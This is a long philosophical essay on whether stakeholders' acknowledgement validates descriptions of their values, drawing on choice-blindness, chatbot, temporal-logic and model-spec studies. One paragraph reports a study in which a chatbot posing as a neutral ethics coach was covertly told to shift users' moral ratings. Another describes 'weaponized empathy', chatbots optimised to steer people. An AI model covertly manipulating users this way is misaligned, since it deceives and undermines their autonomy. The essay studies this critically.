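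The step from the first premise to the second also needs support. A friendship depends partly on how the friends understand it, yet a man who has driven his neighbour to hospital every week for a year may be wrong when he denies being fond of her. The best reason to give more weight to a person's denial about her own values is that "value" here means something a person *holds* to be worth upholding. The man's actions can show his fondness whatever he says, but it is hard to see how someone could hold a thing to be worth upholding while understanding it perfectly well and refusing to stand by it. The argument therefore relies more on this sense of "value" than on Taylor.

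The engineer also needs a way to check whether a volunteer understands his formula. If he can treat every objection as a misunderstanding, nobody can ever reject the formula. He could ask her to predict where it will send the van in cases she hasn't seen. If she predicts correctly and still objects, her objection probably doesn't come from confusion.

Telling her the formula may not be enough for this. *Two Types of Philosophical Therapy* (Spiegel, 2026) quotes Freud's observation that a patient whose doctor simply tells him what his symptom means knows it as little as he did before. Elsewhere, Freud compared such explanations to handing out menus in a famine. Likewise, a volunteer can recite "two points per kilometre" without understanding how it affects an area ten kilometres away.

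### Denying what is true

The volunteer whose model had a negative weight on areas with many recent immigrants was appalled and rejected it. The earlier account assumed that she was sincere, but suppose she does believe immigrant families deserve less and can't admit it to herself. Then she understands a true description of her values and rejects it, so the second premise is false as it stands.

Wittgenstein encountered the problem in his own writing. In 1929 he noticed what he called a Freudian resistance in himself. The sentences he disliked writing down, because they seemed stupid or repelled him, were usually the important ones.

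The engineer could overrule the volunteer, as Freud sometimes overruled his patients. Wittgenstein complained that Freud sometimes treated whichever interpretation satisfied the patient as the right one, and sometimes said the doctor knew better. Majetschak concludes that the correct analysis is then always whichever one the analyst thinks is correct. An engineer who dismissed the volunteer's denial as resistance would be in the same position, because nothing she said could count against his description.

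The blog post on interpretation gives a better reply by separating what makes a description correct from how anyone can tell. An analyst's account of Geoffrey's guilt is correct in the relevant sense when Geoffrey can use it to speak from the guilt itself. People settle whether he is doing so today with ordinary evidence, such as how irritable he gets when the conversation comes near the subject.

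The engineer can look for similar evidence. If the volunteer asks him to delete the weight and is content when the van goes to those areas, her denial is probably genuine. If she finds a new reason each week for leaving the weight in, it probably isn't. A weaker form of the second premise still holds. An informed rejection defeats a description unless there is independent evidence that the person is deceiving herself.

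### Skills without words

Michael Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering in curves. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and one who denied it would be wrong. That doesn't count against the argument, though, because the rule describes how cyclists balance, not what they care about.

A harder case is a driver who has delivered for the charity for twenty years. At each door he judges how long to stay, but he would struggle to explain how he decides. His concern for the people he visits is real, but it consists largely in how he does the job. If acknowledgement required him to state his values himself, he would have none that a specification could describe.

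The acknowledgement test only requires the driver to recognise his values in a description. People can often say that something is wrong long before they can say why. On Ben-Moshe's reading, Wittgenstein thought that people can come to see a pattern in someone's life by comparing the right cases. The engineer could describe two visits and ask the driver which of them he would be ashamed of.

The driver may still reject every wording he sees. The argument then implies that nobody has yet written a correct specification of what he values, which may be true. The charity would then do better to let him decide how long to stay at each stop than to have the software set the time.

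### Being wrong about one's own values

A description of a volunteer's values can be accurate even if her values are bad. The argument is therefore not affected by the kind of realism about value that holds that some things are worth caring about whether or not anyone cares about them. If this realism is right, a volunteer who puts taking turns before need may be making a moral mistake, which matters when the charity decides whether to build her values into the software.

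Another kind of realism does threaten the argument. On this view, a person's feelings and dispositions settle what she values, and she can misread them just as she can misread other people's. Suppose a man says he puts his family before his work, and his wife tells him it is the other way round. He understands her but denies it, then admits at sixty that she was right. A realist will say that her description was true all along and that he took thirty years to recognize it. Someone who follows Taylor may answer that the man's new understanding has partly changed his values, and that he now reads the changed values back into his past.

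It would be very hard to show which of them is right about him. But both would be less sure of the wife's description if he had gone on denying it for the rest of his life. So a realist can hold that a description can be true without being acknowledged, and still treat acknowledgement as strong evidence, which other evidence may outweigh.

If the realist is right, the second premise is too strong. But an engineer who has spent two months watching someone plan delivery rounds knows much less about her than the wife knew about her husband. And even if the engineer's description of the planner were true, he couldn't say that she endorsed it.

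### Stakeholders who cannot answer

The argument applies only to those who have some understanding of what they value. As far as anyone knows, a hen has no view about what she values, so the first premise doesn't apply to her. A description of what is good for her can therefore be correct without her acknowledgement.

A description of what hens prefer can be wrong, and people have to find that out by investigation, as they do with causes. In 1965 a British government committee under Rogers Brambell advised against floors of fine hexagonal wire in hens' cages. In 1973 Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between floors, and the hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended. This is good evidence about those floors, but it doesn't show that a hen would choose a cage.

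An infant can't yet say whether a description of his values is correct. Until he can, a parent can speak for him, but she acknowledges only her own view of what is good for him. If he later approves of her description, that is also weak evidence that it was correct, because his upbringing helped to form the values he uses to judge it.

People find it difficult to speak for others, even adults they know well. In a 2006 review of studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time when they predicted what medical treatment a patient would want. Unlike an infant, those patients had had years to make their wishes known.

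Future people can't be observed, and what they will value depends partly on the institutions and systems that people leave them, possibly including the specification itself. If the charity builds a depot to last forty years, it can't discover what "fair" will mean to households in the 2060s, because that isn't settled yet. It can say that it is guessing, and build something those households can alter.

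None of these stakeholders can acknowledge a description, but Cavell's kind of acknowledgement doesn't require them to. A hungry baby in Harbour has a claim on a charity whose boxes contain only tins, and the charity can respond by adding infant formula. It can't say that the baby endorses the new box, but it can say whose judgement it relied on, perhaps a parent's or a nurse's, so that others know whom to question.

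### Why a yes is not enough

Ben-Moshe attributes to Wittgenstein the view that a reason is correct *if* the person agrees with it. Majetschak adds that only the patient's acceptance could show an interpretation to be right. Combined with the "only if" of the Big Typescript, these claims imply that being correct consists entirely in the person's agreement. The three-step argument doesn't support that conclusion, because its second premise covers only what follows when someone rejects a description, not when she accepts one.

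Wittgenstein himself did not always trust people's agreement. He told his friend Rush Rhees in 1946 that Freud's account of dreams tempts people to say "Yes, of course, it must be like that", and Syrigos reports that he called it a powerful mythology. The blog post also argues that a patient's agreement does not settle the matter as a general rule, since the patient may agree without thinking carefully or out of attachment to the analyst.

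A person can carefully and sincerely endorse a description of her values that is wrong or incomplete. Suppose a volunteer reads "the neediest area comes first" on Monday, understands it, and says that this is what she means by fair. On Thursday she reads "no area comes first two weeks running" and says the same. If her acknowledgement were sufficient, both would be correct and complete statements of what fairness means to her. But Moorside is the poorest area and it came first last week, so the van should go there under the first rule and somewhere else under the second. She probably cares about both need and taking turns, but the engineer can't tell from either sentence which should take priority when they conflict.

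## When agreement is a poor guide

The volunteer who endorsed both "the neediest area comes first" and "no area comes first two weeks running" read each rule carefully and meant what she said. People are often less careful, and some will accept the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier.

### A survey that reversed itself

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment with 160 people in a park in Sweden. Each person filled in a survey on a clipboard, rating 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). In one group, 81 people rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

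The researchers then asked each person to read three of the answers aloud and explain them, but two of the three statements had been reversed. The originals were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant folded that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered the reversed statements. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

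Participants corrected 47% of the reversed statements, counting those they mentioned only in the interview afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. They had generally taken clear positions on the statements they let through. On average, an unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even where they had marked a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

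Many participants went on to defend the reversed view. Three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing which ones followed a reversal. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions to begin with, because that would mean half of Sweden has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that some of the flexibility may be to people's credit, since the issues are complicated. Trust probably plays a part too, since someone who finds her own mark beside a statement has good reason to think she agreed with it. Even the participants who did object mostly assumed that they had misread the question. The charity's engineer would invite the same mistake if he began with "this is what you told us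 in March".

The result also gives a rough idea of how much a yes is worth. Suppose the engineer thinks his description of a volunteer is equally likely to be right or to be the reverse of what she believes. Suppose also that she always accepts a right description and, like the people in the park, corrects a reversed one 47% of the time. If she accepts his description, the probability that it is right is

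0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53) ≈ 65%.

If she rejects the description, he knows it is wrong. Real people also sometimes reject accurate descriptions, so their rejection is not quite conclusive, but it is still much more informative than their agreement.

People may be even less attentive when they judge something that matters little to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the trick on the kind of ratings engineers use to train preference models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one and explained why. In 200 cases, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, the participant praised it as specific and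 accurate. At that detection rate, a yes would raise the engineer's confidence only from 50% to 52%.

The experiment shows that asking raters to confirm their records would catch few errors. It doesn't show that 91%, or any other share, of ratings in ordinary systems are wrong, because those systems record the choice before anyone could swap it. Some errors would also be hard to find later. When Wu swapped a tenth of the ratings and trained a preference model on the result, the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

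Accepting a wrong description can also change a person's preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments have come to like the swapped-in option more, at least for the next few seconds. So the engineer shouldn't trick his volunteers, but he could openly tell a volunteer that one of the ten lines in her description is false and ask her to find it. If she can't, her approval of the other nine is weak evidence that they are accurate.

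### A chatbot's account of its friends

A language model, unlike the clipboard, can supply arguments for the reversed answers. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot called Day for about a month. They then showed the participants, in a long interview, how an AI had interpreted their chats. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each.

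The participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature. The AI answered the same items on each person's behalf, using only the chats. On the six-point scale, its answer matched the participant's exactly 30% of the time and was within one point 64% of the time. Two answers picked at random would match exactly 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time, so the AI had learned something, though less than the 64% suggests. For the value of developing one's own ideas, it came within one point three-quarters of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance put the agreement at 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Presumably almost everybody rated that value highly, so always guessing "high" would have done as well. On that measure, agreement was highest for humility, at 0.48.

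The AI wrote four answers to each of five questions in each participant's name. Two of the questions, on wealth and on community versus individual freedom, were the same for everyone. Each participant had written the other three as questions for vetting a possible friend. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the AI had produced it.

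| What the AI wrote from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Their own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could clearly tell their own views from the opposite. But answers based on a month of chat did only slightly better than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire, and answers based on random scores were still rated around the middle of the scale, partly because they were general and agreeable. The ratings also reflect both what an answer says and how it sounds. One man gave a 6 both to an answer that imitated him and to one that was meant to contradict him, and explained that the two weren't contradictory.

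The participants' rejections were more informative. One man laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. A woman had told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the AI gave her the top score for wanting to avoid shame. She had given herself a 3 because she doesn't much care what others think of her. Another man enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react, and the AI interpreted this as a desire for power. People often accepted the direction of a score but objected to its strength.

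The AI sometimes persuaded participants that its rating of their values was more accurate than their own. One participant had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country a 5, but the AI gave him a 2 because he had never brought the subject up. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may just as easily have been persuaded by fluent writing to give up a value he holds, since people have plenty of values they don't mention to a chatbot. Yun and colleagues suspect the latter and call it automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

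When the participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire to the AI's. Yet 13 of the 20 agreed at the end that AI can understand human values, though some of them may already have thought so beforehand. Only seven agreed that AI can *have* human values. Yun and colleagues stress that they measured how well the AI seemed to understand people, and that a persuasive explanation can make it seem to understand them better even when the explanation is inaccurate.

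They warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot sounds caring and understanding while its makers have optimised it to steer people or get information out of them. Someone manipulated by a friend can usually guess at the friend's motives, such as money or affection, but can't see what aims a model was trained to serve. They suggest that chatbots keep support separate from suggestion, show the evidence behind each claim about a person, and give reasons for and against the claim.

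*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that was instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach and spend five minutes discussing an immoral act, which the user had already rated from 1 to 9. The chatbot had to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without revealing the direction. Its instructions also called for a final rating that was "more justified and more reflective". A user could leave the conversation with a new opinion and with reasons for it that she believed she had worked out herself.

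That makes it hard to sort good influence from bad by asking the person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how AI use can disempower people, counts a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents her. A person whom the ethics coach had steered could meet all of those conditions, and one would have to read the coach's instructions to see what was wrong.

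### Values that shrink to fit

A person's values can change without anyone arguing with her. In "Value Capture" (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, and who enter a setting that offers them a simpler version, usually a number. They then come to reason from the simpler version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about steps, or joins a social network to talk to people and ends up caring about likes.

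A person who has come to treat the measure as the value itself no longer notices when the two differ. If the charity pinned its scores to the wall, the share of volunteers who endorse the formula might rise from 60% to 90% within half a year. The engineer might be pleased with that survey result, though it ought to worry him.

Nguyen objects that a ready-made measure has not been fitted to the life of the person who adopts it. A step counter, for example, does not count swimming. But people also pick up good values from institutions. A volunteer may join the charity to meet people and learn there to care about who is hungry, and few would say that the charity had captured her. To distinguish capture from this kind of learning, the engineer could have volunteers judge twenty past rounds and write down their reasons before the scores are posted, then repeat the exercise six months later. If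 their verdicts have moved towards the score and their reasons have shrunk to "it got 22", capture is the likely explanation.

People can also adjust their wants to what they can get, forming what philosophers call *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with one's limits, because the fox doesn't know what he is doing. Amartya Sen cited a related example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only about one in forty described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Sen argued that the widows had learned not to expect better.

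So if a Hillside household that has always come last says it doesn't mind, the engineer has some reason to doubt that it finds the order fair. But he can't discard its answer. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against assuming that people who put up with deprivation have lost the ability to judge their own situation. They may see it clearly and be making the best of poor options. A better response is to change the options, for example by having the van visit Hillside first for two months, and then ask again. If the household now objects to going back to last place, its earlier contentment was probably adaptation, though it may just have got used to early deliveries.

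### The same question on another day

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. On cases that divided the participants, individuals departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time. On easy cases in the larger of the paper's two studies, they did so about 1% of the time or less.

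Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Each session included the same six cases twice, in shuffled order and layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. A person's stability on a case is the share of her answers that went to the patient she chose more often. This measure slightly overstates consistency, because someone who tossed a coin ten times would usually get one side more often than the other and would have an average stability of about 62%. She would depart from her usual answer 38% of the time, so a departure rate of 20% is about halfway to tossing a coin.

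The title's question matters because an engineer should treat a change of mind differently from noise. Suppose a volunteer is asked the same question on five evenings and answers Hillside, Hillside, Hillside, Harbour, Harbour. The engineer should record Hillside, the majority answer, if the variation is noise, but Harbour if she has changed her mind.

Keswani and colleagues found that in two groups, together nearly half of the participants, people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they might have been working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Another 153 people kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. Models fitted to these people's choices made more mistakes, by 16 percentage points in one comparison with the steadiest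 group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a person's answers changed, however long they keep collecting them.

Repeating a question within a session helps somewhat to distinguish noise from real changes in values, since few people's values change that quickly. Comparing sessions held at different times also helps. If people had been steadily changing their minds, models fitted to sessions far apart should have differed much more than models fitted to neighbouring ones. They differed only slightly more (the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was −0.12), which suggests that most of the instability was noise, at least over two weeks. Values may well change more over two years.

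The unstable answers came disproportionately from hard cases, from people who took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, from people who took longer to decide. The question is often difficult, and an engineer who used only the stable answers would have the least data from the volunteers who find it difficult.

The remaining option is to ask people what happened. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a dataset built this way, though it covers preferences in general rather than moral ones. People rated the same 52 items in seven surveys, forecast their own later ratings, explained the forecasts they got wrong, and judged which of their changes were temporary and which would last. Such a record can show that someone's ratings changed after a particular event and stayed changed. But the person's explanation of the change is also a self-report, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other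 self-reports.

### Agreement after reflection

Perhaps agreement should count only when people reach it under good conditions. John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to do this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which describes *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident of, leaving out those she made when upset or when she stood to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together.

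The volunteer with two rules could try this. She first combines them into one rule: no area comes first two weeks running unless it is at least 15 percentage points poorer than every other area. Then she checks the cases. Moorside's poverty rate is 45% and Hillside's is 30%, so Moorside qualifies for the exception every week and no other area ever gets a turn, which she didn't intend. She could raise the threshold to 20 points, or decide that Moorside's need outweighs everyone else's turn. Either way, she learns something about her values that she hadn't learned from saying yes earlier.

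Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that people can make their prejudices consistent without making them any more credible. Someone who starts from a captured value, or from low expectations, might end up with a consistent system built around it. Many people in the Swedish park gave good arguments for a view that came from a slip of paper, which shows how easily this could begin. Hall and colleagues think some of these attitudes might have lasted if nobody had explained the trick.

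Rawls's defenders answer that reflection should be wide, taking in other people's arguments and whatever is known about where one's judgements came from. A household that learns how people adapt to always coming last has a reason to reconsider its own contentment. This is a good answer, but it relies on the household learning about this adaptation and admitting that it might have adapted too. Two people who reflect equally well may also reach different conclusions.

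Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI, wants "fair principles for alignment that receive reflective endorsement" from people whose moral beliefs vary widely, as Yun and colleagues quote him. He does not ask designers to find the true morality first. A volunteer who thinks need should always come first might, on reflection, endorse a rule that combines need with taking turns, because it is a fair basis for working with people who disagree with her. Such endorsement is a sensible standard for a charity with one van. But she would be endorsing terms for living with other people's values, and she could still deny that the rule describes her own.

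### The self who knows better

Reflection takes time that the volunteers may not have, so one could try to predict where it would lead. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI trying to give Fred what he wants gives him box B.

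Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. But suppose a program reports that one of the volunteers, after a thousand years of careful thought, would want to sell the van and spend the money on lobbying for higher benefits. She reads this and doesn't recognise herself in it. If a description of her values must meet Wittgenstein's condition that she acknowledge it, this description fails even if the prediction is accurate.

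Connie Rosati objected in 1995 to theories that define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed. To know everything relevant to her life, a person would need to have so many experiences that she might become somebody else, and it isn't obvious why the original person should defer to her. David Sobel had argued a year earlier that no one could have all the necessary knowledge at once. For example, someone who has known great luxury can no longer know what a simple life is like for people who have never known anything else.

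Peter Railton had already offered a partial answer in 1986. He thought we should ask what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want. An informed volunteer might have lost her taste for cheap tea and still advise her ordinary self to buy it, because her ordinary self enjoys it. This approach handles differences in taste and circumstances well, but it works less well if the informed self has come to care about different things, because her advice will then reflect values that the volunteer doesn't share.

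Rosati suggested idealising a person only in ways that she would accept, under ordinary good conditions, as making the advice worth following. Most people would gladly consult a version of themselves who had seen up-to-date poverty figures, but fewer would hand over their decisions to one who had thought for a thousand years. Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar clause, under which the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish it to. He used *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. In the example of Fred's box, the distance is short. Other wishes might seem obvious only after years of education, and some might remain incomprehensible.

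For wishes at a moderate distance, the explanation could proceed in small steps, with the volunteer agreeing to each before hearing the next. If she concludes that she should sell the van, that conclusion is hers too. People ordinarily come to accept surprising ideas this way, and nothing is wrong with it in principle. But the five-minute ethics coach also used steps that people could accept. Her agreement to every step is good evidence only if each step gave her a reason and none relied on pressure or on her being tired.

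In practice, the engineer can't ask the idealised volunteer anything. If his program predicts that she would want the van sold, he can check this only against the opinion of the actual volunteer, whose judgment the program is supposed to improve on. An engineer who believes in lobbying might readily accept a prediction that everybody else, once idealised, would believe in it too. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to speak for the "real" selves of others can ignore what those others actually want, and can even oppress them in the name of the victims' own freedom.

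Yudkowsky considered a safeguard he called the last judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome once and could veto it but not change it. Such a judge would probably have let Fred have box B, and might have saved the van. But the judge would have to notice that something was wrong, and the people in the park noticed about half the time when looking at their own opinions.

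## Whether people can read what they are asked to approve

Like Yudkowsky's last judge, a volunteer can object to the charity's formula only if she can tell where it will send the van. Some engineers write rules for robots in a notation that is supposed to make it easy to tell what the robots will do.

### Rules about time

*Temporal logic* is a family of notations for stating what must happen over time. In one of them, linear temporal logic, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". The charity could write

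G(*low* → F *visit*).

In words, whenever Hillside runs low on food, the van visits then or later. Every symbol has an exact meaning, so a computer can check whether a schedule obeys the rule. The rule sets no deadline, so a schedule that sends the van ten years later obeys it. A second notation, signal temporal logic, adds measurements and deadlines, so the engineer could require a visit within three days.

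Researchers often claim that people can read formal specifications and use them to check what a robot will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people. They then ran their own test with 62 adults, a few of whom knew the field well.

Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. The rules were specified in signal temporal logic and shown as raw formulas, indented English text, or a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, which required bringing the flag home and keeping clear of the red players, who stood still. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plan could obey them and still lose.

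Participants were right 45% of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the cases were valid. Participants liked the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

Participants usually recognized valid rules, but they usually missed it when the rules allowed blue to lose, which is the error that matters most for approval. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Similarly, a volunteer might try the charity's formula on one ordinary week, like the result, and check no further.

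Participants were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. People who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score somewhat higher. But the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the field were very confident whether they were right or wrong. That group is too small to rule out a modest difference in confidence, but the result gives stakeholders little reason to rely on an expert's confidence.

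Siu and colleagues do not claim that these figures apply to working robots, since the participants were new to the game and had little at stake. The task was also harder than ordinary reading, because participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed. But anyone who endorses a rule faces much the same task, since the system may do anything the rule permits.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up study with 55 people, some of whom had to draw routes before answering. They had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". These participants were right 66% of the time, or 67% if the software also told them whether their routes obeyed the rules. People who answered without drawing were right 62% of the time. The differences were not significant,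 and drawing the routes took almost twice as long. Scores were higher than in the earlier study partly because there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%.

One participant said they had imagined the robot as "suicidal" and trying to get caught. That is a sensible way to read a rule for software that may exploit any loophole in it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, or having software find loopholes and show them to whoever is checking the rule.

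### Familiar words with exact meanings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic. The project began at a research talk, where the speaker made a mistake in introducing the notation that neither he nor most of the audience noticed. Students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used the notation were asked to translate between it and English in both directions. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

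| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without it, the charity's rule would be *low* → F *visit*, which applies only to the first day. If Hillside has enough food on Monday and runs low on Tuesday, the van never has to come. The English sentence "if Hillside runs low, the van will visit" sounds as if it applies every day, so a volunteer who reads the formula that way would approve a rule that gives Hillside almost no protection.

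"Until" can require more than readers notice. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that there is no cookie until the homework is done. In linear temporal logic, this rule also requires that the homework eventually gets done, which a parent who states the rule can't guarantee. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 missed this requirement when they translated formulas into English. Other people assumed that whatever holds "until" some moment must stop at that moment, so that the child has to eat a cookie as soon as the homework is finished.

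Practice may help people avoid these misreadings. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that drills people on them. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, and the missing G accounted for 29% of the mistakes. The site gives people more of what they find difficult, so 23% is not an error rate for readers in general. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches people to read temporal logic, but leaves measuring how well they learn to later research.

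A formula can still be hard to understand after it is translated into English. The tutor's software renders one as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its makers admit is confusing. Back-translation has the same limitation, because a more exact description is also harder to follow.

### Summaries of a model nobody can read

The participants in these studies at least had symbols with fixed meanings to read. A learned preference model is usually a neural network, and hardly any of its parameters mean anything on their own. A volunteer who dislikes the charity's formula can ask for the 2 to be changed to a 1, but she can't pick out a number to change in a network.

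An engineer can instead give her a summary of the choices the network learned from. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to produce one. A language model looks at pairs of answers, with the one people preferred marked, and proposes principles that would explain each preference. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests whether each remaining principle favours the preferred answer, favours the other one or doesn't apply, and drops those that do badly. The researchers call the resulting short list, written in plain English, a constitution. They measure its quality by how often a language model that follows it makes the same choices as the people did.

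A list like this omits people's reasons because the data never contained them. When a volunteer skips Moorside because it came first last week, the data show only that she picked a nearer and less poor area. The program might propose "prefer nearer areas", and since distance often coincides with her other reasons, the principle could pass the test. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that the method relies heavily on this first step, in which the language model must infer a general principle from a single choice.

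The list also leaves out how the principles combine. Suppose the charity's summary has three: prefer poorer areas, prefer nearer areas, and prefer areas that did not come first last week. Moorside is much poorer than Harbour, but it is further away and came first last week. If each principle gets one vote, Harbour wins two to one. A language model given the same list might give poverty the most weight and choose Moorside. Every volunteer could approve all three principles without knowing which area would be chosen.

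Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same principles: a majority vote and a language model acting as judge. The two methods agreed on 73% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result also depends on which model writes the constitution. Constitutions from different language models led to the same vote 73% of the time, compared with 81% for constitutions from the same model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it.

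Even then, the list would summarise people's choices, not the network that engineers trained on them. The network may have learned something from those choices that none of the principles covers, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Plain words, uncertain application

Some developers write the principles first and train their models to follow them. OpenAI, for example, publishes its Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave. Much of it is easy to understand. Most readers know roughly what "assume best intentions" means, but would find it much harder to predict what a model trained on that phrase will do when a stranger asks about a dangerous chemical.

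Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where the principles don't settle what a model should do. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

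Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Different companies train their models on different principles, so some of this is expected. To test one document more closely, the researchers asked three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample of requests, a majority of the judges found all five answers non-compliant 1.1% of the time. This rose to 5.1% in a sample of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another.

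Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In some cases they found that two rules contradicted each other. A model that helped with a risky request broke a safety rule, and one that refused broke the rule about assuming best intentions. Their inference is reasonable for the cases they checked by hand, but five models can also all answer badly when the rules are sound. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the 5.1% figure doesn't measure how often the document fails in ordinary use.

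The judges also disagreed with each other. On average they found fault with 40% of answers, so if they had judged at random at that rate, two of them would have agreed

0.4² + 0.6² = 52%

of the time. They actually agreed about 72% of the time. A standard measure called kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, (72 − 52)/(100 − 52) ≈ 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

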